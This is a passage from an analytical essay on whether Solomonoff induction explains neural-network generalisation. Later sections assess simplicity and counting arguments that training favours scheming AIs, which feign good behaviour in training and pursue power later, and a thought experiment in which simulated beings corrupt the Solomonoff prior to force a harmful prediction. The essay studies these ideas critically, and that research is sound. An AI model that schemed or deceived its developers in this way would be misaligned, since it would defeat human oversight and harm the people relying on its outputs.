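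They also don't think that people supply the right assumptions by hand. In computer vision, networks with few built-in assumptions overtook systems that relied on hand-designed features, and architectures with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. General-purpose models now work on increasingly arbitrary tasks. Universal induction is the only explanation they know of for where a general bias could come from, because another method can outperform it only by containing additional information about the data. They conclude that algorithmic information theory should play a fundamental role in explaining how AI systems generalise.

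The guarantee in this argument requires dominance, which real systems lack. It also ignores running time, and a theory with no limit on computation can't explain why one practical architecture generalises better than another. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. They leave open how much of its design is a historical accident.

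Networks may also have a different bias, even if a preference for short programs is the only one with a guarantee. They may succeed on many tasks because people give them tasks that resemble their training data. Engineers also still add knowledge that this general preference does not contain. For example, they train image classifiers on mirrored photographs so that the networks can learn that a mirrored cat is still a cat.

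Ebtekar and colleagues accept that nobody has shown whether networks favour all short programs. They recommend measuring how close to universal the bias is that successful architectures have before any training. Sterkenburg is less hopeful about the comparison with Solomonoff, but his advice leads to much the same experiments.

### Training is a cheap search over programs

A bolder argument describes training itself as a cheap approximation of Solomonoff induction. Lucius Bushnaq's version uses the same count of fixed-length programs as *From SLT to AIT*:

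1. A setting of a network's weights acts like a program on a machine with limited time and memory.
2. Simple functions correspond to exponentially more settings than complicated ones, just as they correspond to more programs of a fixed length.
3. Among the settings that fit the data, training tends to end up where there are more of them.

Premise 1 requires a weak version of the ability to run any program. Premise 2 requires the exponential preference for short programs, including a lower bound on the volume of simple functions that nobody has proved for ordinary networks. Premise 3 has no counterpart in Solomonoff's theory, which uses all programs at once and so needs no search. The approximation must take little compute, so it has to depend on programs' running time. At best, the argument would therefore give bounded regret against programs that are both short and fast.

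*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) presents evidence from inside trained networks. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. He uses "program" to mean any solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The architecture is like a generic grid of electronic components that training configures into a particular circuit.

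One of his examples is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 from about 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect, which is known as grokking. By then, the network represented each number as a point on a circle, combined the two inputs with trigonometric identities, and output the answer whose angle matched the sum.

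In another example, researchers traced connections through InceptionV1, an image classifier. A unit that responds to dog heads gets strong inputs from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge-detecting units help detect wheels, faces and buildings.

These examples are good evidence that weights can contain a real algorithm, but grokking fits poorly with the claim that training behaves like Solomonoff induction. Each answer contains log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits of information, so memorising the roughly 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits. Suppose a program for modular addition takes 200 bits. Under Solomonoff's prior, the rule would become more probable than memorisation after about 30 pairs. The transformer was trained on more than a hundred times as many pairs, yet it memorised them first and found the rule only after long further training. Furman describes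 the set-up as heavily regularised, meaning that the training procedure itself discouraged complicated solutions.

The transformer's algorithm was not the shortest one either. Modular addition takes one short line in most programming languages, while the network used sines and cosines at several frequencies. That is compact compared with a table of answers, but the relevant measure is how compactly the architecture can implement an algorithm, rather than how short the algorithm is in a general-purpose language.

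Furman's definition of a program also does not mention length. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, each with only one or two inputs, can compute every Boolean function, including a lookup table of random answers. Finding small parts wired together therefore doesn't show a preference for short programs. We would also need to know that the whole circuit is small compared with others that fit the data.

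Furman's argument from approximation theory does address size. To approximate arbitrary smooth functions, a network needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is infeasible for a photograph with a million pixels. But a network of moderate size can compute any function that a Boolean circuit of moderate size can. Some functions that deep networks can compute with few units need exponentially many units in shallow networks, and these are typically functions built up step by step. Furman infers that the problems networks solve in practice probably have this kind of structure. That seems right, but it connects networks with small circuits rather than short programs.

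One objection is that most trained networks look like a mess inside. Furman answers with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists measure and damage individual transistors in a microprocessor while it runs video games. They would fail to understand the chip, although it is certainly running a program. The analogy shows that failing to find a program is only weak evidence against one, but it gives no reason to think a network contains one. Furman concedes that the clean examples don't show that networks always learn such algorithms, or that they have a consistent bias towards simplicity.

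Most critics of the cheap-search argument attack premise 3. A wheel is a simple idea, they argue, but it is hard for evolution to produce, since evolution improves designs in small steps. Gradient descent also changes a network in small steps. It can learn a solution only if a series of improvements leads there from a typical starting point, and for the parity of many inputs there may be no such series. Critics therefore expect training to favor solutions that are simple given what the network has already learned, rather than the simplest solutions overall.

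Bushnaq agreed that what training can find matters a great deal and called his argument a simplified first sketch. He added that a learner that takes small steps can still acquire better rules for what to think about next, and could then reach ideas that no direct path of small improvements leads to. This is plausible, but it weakens the comparison with Solomonoff's prior, because the programs such a learner finds depend on its history as well as on their length.

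Another comparison from the same debate involves networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. Some researchers suspect that these networks add up many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance at finding the right answer. Solomonoff induction also combines the predictions of many programs. However, training may select circuits that make up for one another's weaknesses, whereas Bayes' rule adjusts each program's weight according to how well that program alone predicted the data.

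### Training favours simple goals

Some AI safety researchers use the preference for short programs to predict what goals advanced AI systems will have. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses AIs that perform well in training to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use basic machine learning methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

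Evan Hubinger gives a simplicity argument for expecting this in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He imagines rewriting a network's algorithm in a programming language such as Python and asks how long the code would be. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of Carlsmith's report, notes how close this is to Kolmogorov complexity. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training favours networks whose algorithms have short code.
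2. Any highly capable AI needs a model of the world and a way to plan, so the main difference in length comes from the goal.
3. An AI that wants what its developers intended needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out for itself that behaving well in training will serve that goal.
4. Schemers therefore have shorter code, and training favours them.

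Premise 1 requires the exponential preference for short programs. Premise 3 requires a system that can carry out elaborate planning and a prior that ignores how long the planning takes. The argument doesn't use dominance. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of Hubinger's case, accepts that deceptive models are slower and use more computation, but argues that a bias towards less computation would make models too weak to compete. Hubinger stresses how little anyone understands the biases of machine learning, so he separately analyses scenarios where the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes and where it doesn't.

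The size of the schemer's advantage depends on what the world model already contains. Suppose the intended goal takes 300 bits to describe from scratch, and the simplest schemer's goal takes 20. M would then give that schemer 2²⁸⁰ times as much weight. But an AI that understands its developers well already represents what they want, so its goal could be a pointer to that representation. If the pointer takes 30 bits, the factor falls to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and ten extra bits of code for scheming would cancel the advantage.

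A related argument is based on counting goals instead of measuring them. Many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few would make it want what its developers intended, so a schemer seems the more likely result. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would also prove that networks can't generalise. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the examples is wrong for nearly all other pairs, but the network still learned to add.

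Networks can learn the bad functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to fit their training data and fail on other data. These networks got nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on the test data, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. In the example Belrose and Pope illustrate, ordinary training avoided all such solutions and reached 98.5% test accuracy.

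Defenders of counting arguments answer that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or weight settings. To memorise 992 sums, a network needs about 14,000 bits (992 × log₂ 19,999) to store the answers alone. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 13,000 more bits free than memorising does, so about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as many settings contain the addition program as contain the memorised answers. On a machine that ignores unused bits, the corrected count therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

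This answers the parody, but it turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument. A reply posted under the essay accepts this and calls the arguments "two sides of the same coin". An AI's code might contain the words "the goal is" and then take whatever random bits come next as its goal. That code is shorter than code that specifies helpfulness, and each way of filling in the bits gives another possible schemer. If almost every goal leads to scheming and the intended goal takes a 30-bit pointer, the schemers together outweigh the intended AI by a factor of about 2³⁰, or a billion. Any bits of code that scheming requires but honest behaviour doesn't would reduce this factor.

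Belrose and Pope also reject premise 2. They doubt that an AI would have a planning engine with a separate slot for its goal, because such an engine has to keep information that would be useful only for goals the AI doesn't have. A network specialised for its task can save that capacity. In their view, an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and its "goal" is just a summary of its behaviour. If so, the length of the goal alone has little effect on what training selects. It is uncertain how far this applies to very capable systems, since an AI that has to handle many unfamiliar tasks gains more from general planning.

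Another objection is that deep learning adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. The fixed size is not a serious obstacle to the argument, because unused weights could favour short algorithms, just as unused bits do in fixed-length programs.

The fixed running time matters more, because premise 3 relies on planning that takes extra computation. A prior that penalizes programs by one bit for each doubling of running time only halves the weight of a schemer that computes twice as long. That hardly reduces a billionfold advantage, which fits the suspicion in the reply under the essay that running time is only very weak evidence against deception. But a network with a fixed number of layers has a hard limit on running time, and if the extra planning doesn't fit, no setting of the weights produces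 that schemer. Chain of thought loosens this limit by letting the model spread its planning over many steps.

Belrose and Pope also think the known biases of networks are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues suggest that it could succeed. This evidence is weak for language models. The tendency appears in experiments with numerical inputs, whereas a language model has to respond very differently when a single word such as "not" is added to a sentence. The evidence does not justify their conclusion that the chance of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

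The discussion under their essay includes a more direct test of how goals generalise. In a video game, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin to random places in a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to seek the coin. Countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes, so something like a preference for simple goals influenced what the agent learned. But this agent could not plan to deceive anyone, so the experiment doesn't cover the case that worries Hubinger, in which nearly every goal leads to the same good behaviour during training.

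*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from 2026, describes the general pattern as reasoning that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. The measured biases of networks are a strong reason to expect them to learn addition rather than memorise sums, but no one has made comparable measurements for the goals of advanced AIs. Premise 1 is also unproven, because networks struggle to learn parity even though its code is very short. Solomonoff's theory therefore gives little support to the prediction that training will produce schemers, but refuting this argument would not show that scheming is unlikely.

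### Reasoners inside the programs

Paul Christiano described a stranger consequence of the Solomonoff prior in 2016, and Mark Xu gave a longer account in 2020. Belrose and Pope think that this idea inspired the current literature on scheming. It concerns M itself:

1. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws for long enough that intelligent beings evolve in it.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other worlds, and realise that someone elsewhere may use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions.
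3. They gain control of the part of their universe that the program reads out as its output. They reproduce the other world's data correctly until an important moment, then output whatever serves their own aims.
4. Together, such programs have more weight than the honest program, which describes where the data really come from.

Premise 1 requires both the ability to run any program and no penalty for long running times. Premise 3 requires the same, because the beings may have to simulate the other world to reproduce its data. Premise 4 depends on the exponential preference for short programs. Premise 2 is about what the beings would want and believe, which no property of the prior guarantees.

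Premise 4 could be true, even though the honest program might seem simpler, because that program has to specify both the laws of its universe and where in that universe the data come from, such as one particular camera. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and the location takes 600, for a total of 1,000. The beings can work out which streams of data are likely to affect important decisions, so their program doesn't have to specify one. If their laws also take 400 bits, the place where they write their output takes 100, and they divide their influence evenly among 2²⁰⁰ streams, their effective length is 700 bits. M then gives them 2³⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest program.

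These numbers are invented, and very different ones are just as defensible. If the camera's location took only 200 bits, the honest program would outweigh the programs that contain the beings by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. A predictor with background knowledge on an oracle tape might need only a short pointer to the camera. The programs that contain the beings could read the same tape, but they would gain less from it because they don't have to specify the camera.

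Dominance limits M's total loss but not when the loss occurs. The beings therefore can't mislead M forever, but with an advantage of 2³⁰⁰ they could make it assign nearly all its probability to one false prediction. M would lose about 300 bits on that prediction, and its later predictions would follow the honest program again. But a single false prediction could do serious harm if someone had staked a great deal on it.

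Nobody can run M, so the argument does not describe a practical danger by itself. Belrose and Pope dismiss Solomonoff induction as a theoretical model that nothing real could carry out, and say that neural networks look nothing like it. One critic of the scheming arguments was willing to accept that M has this flaw, but saw it as a reason not to model machine learning with M.

Whether the problem survives a limit on running time depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the beings' program takes 10⁸⁰ steps to reach the point where it can produce the data:

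| Prior | Effect on the program |
|---|---|
| M | None |
| One bit charged for each doubling of running time | Its weight falls by a factor of about 2²⁶⁶ |
| At most 1,000 steps, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment | It produces no output |
| A network with a fixed amount of computation per symbol | No setting of the weights can carry out the simulation |

The mild penalty in the second row would not remove an advantage of 2³⁰⁰. It would also apply to an honest program that simulates our own universe from the beginning, so it might hardly change the comparison between the two. The penalty helps mainly if a fast program can predict the data well without simulating a universe. Such a program could be much longer than the laws of physics, so it might not win.

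Premise 1 fails under a hard limit because no practical network can simulate the evolution of intelligent life step by step, so the argument does not carry over in its original form. A network could still contain a reasoner with its own aims without simulating the world that produced it. But training would have to produce such a reasoner, and the reason for expecting that would again be the unproven premise that training favours short algorithms.
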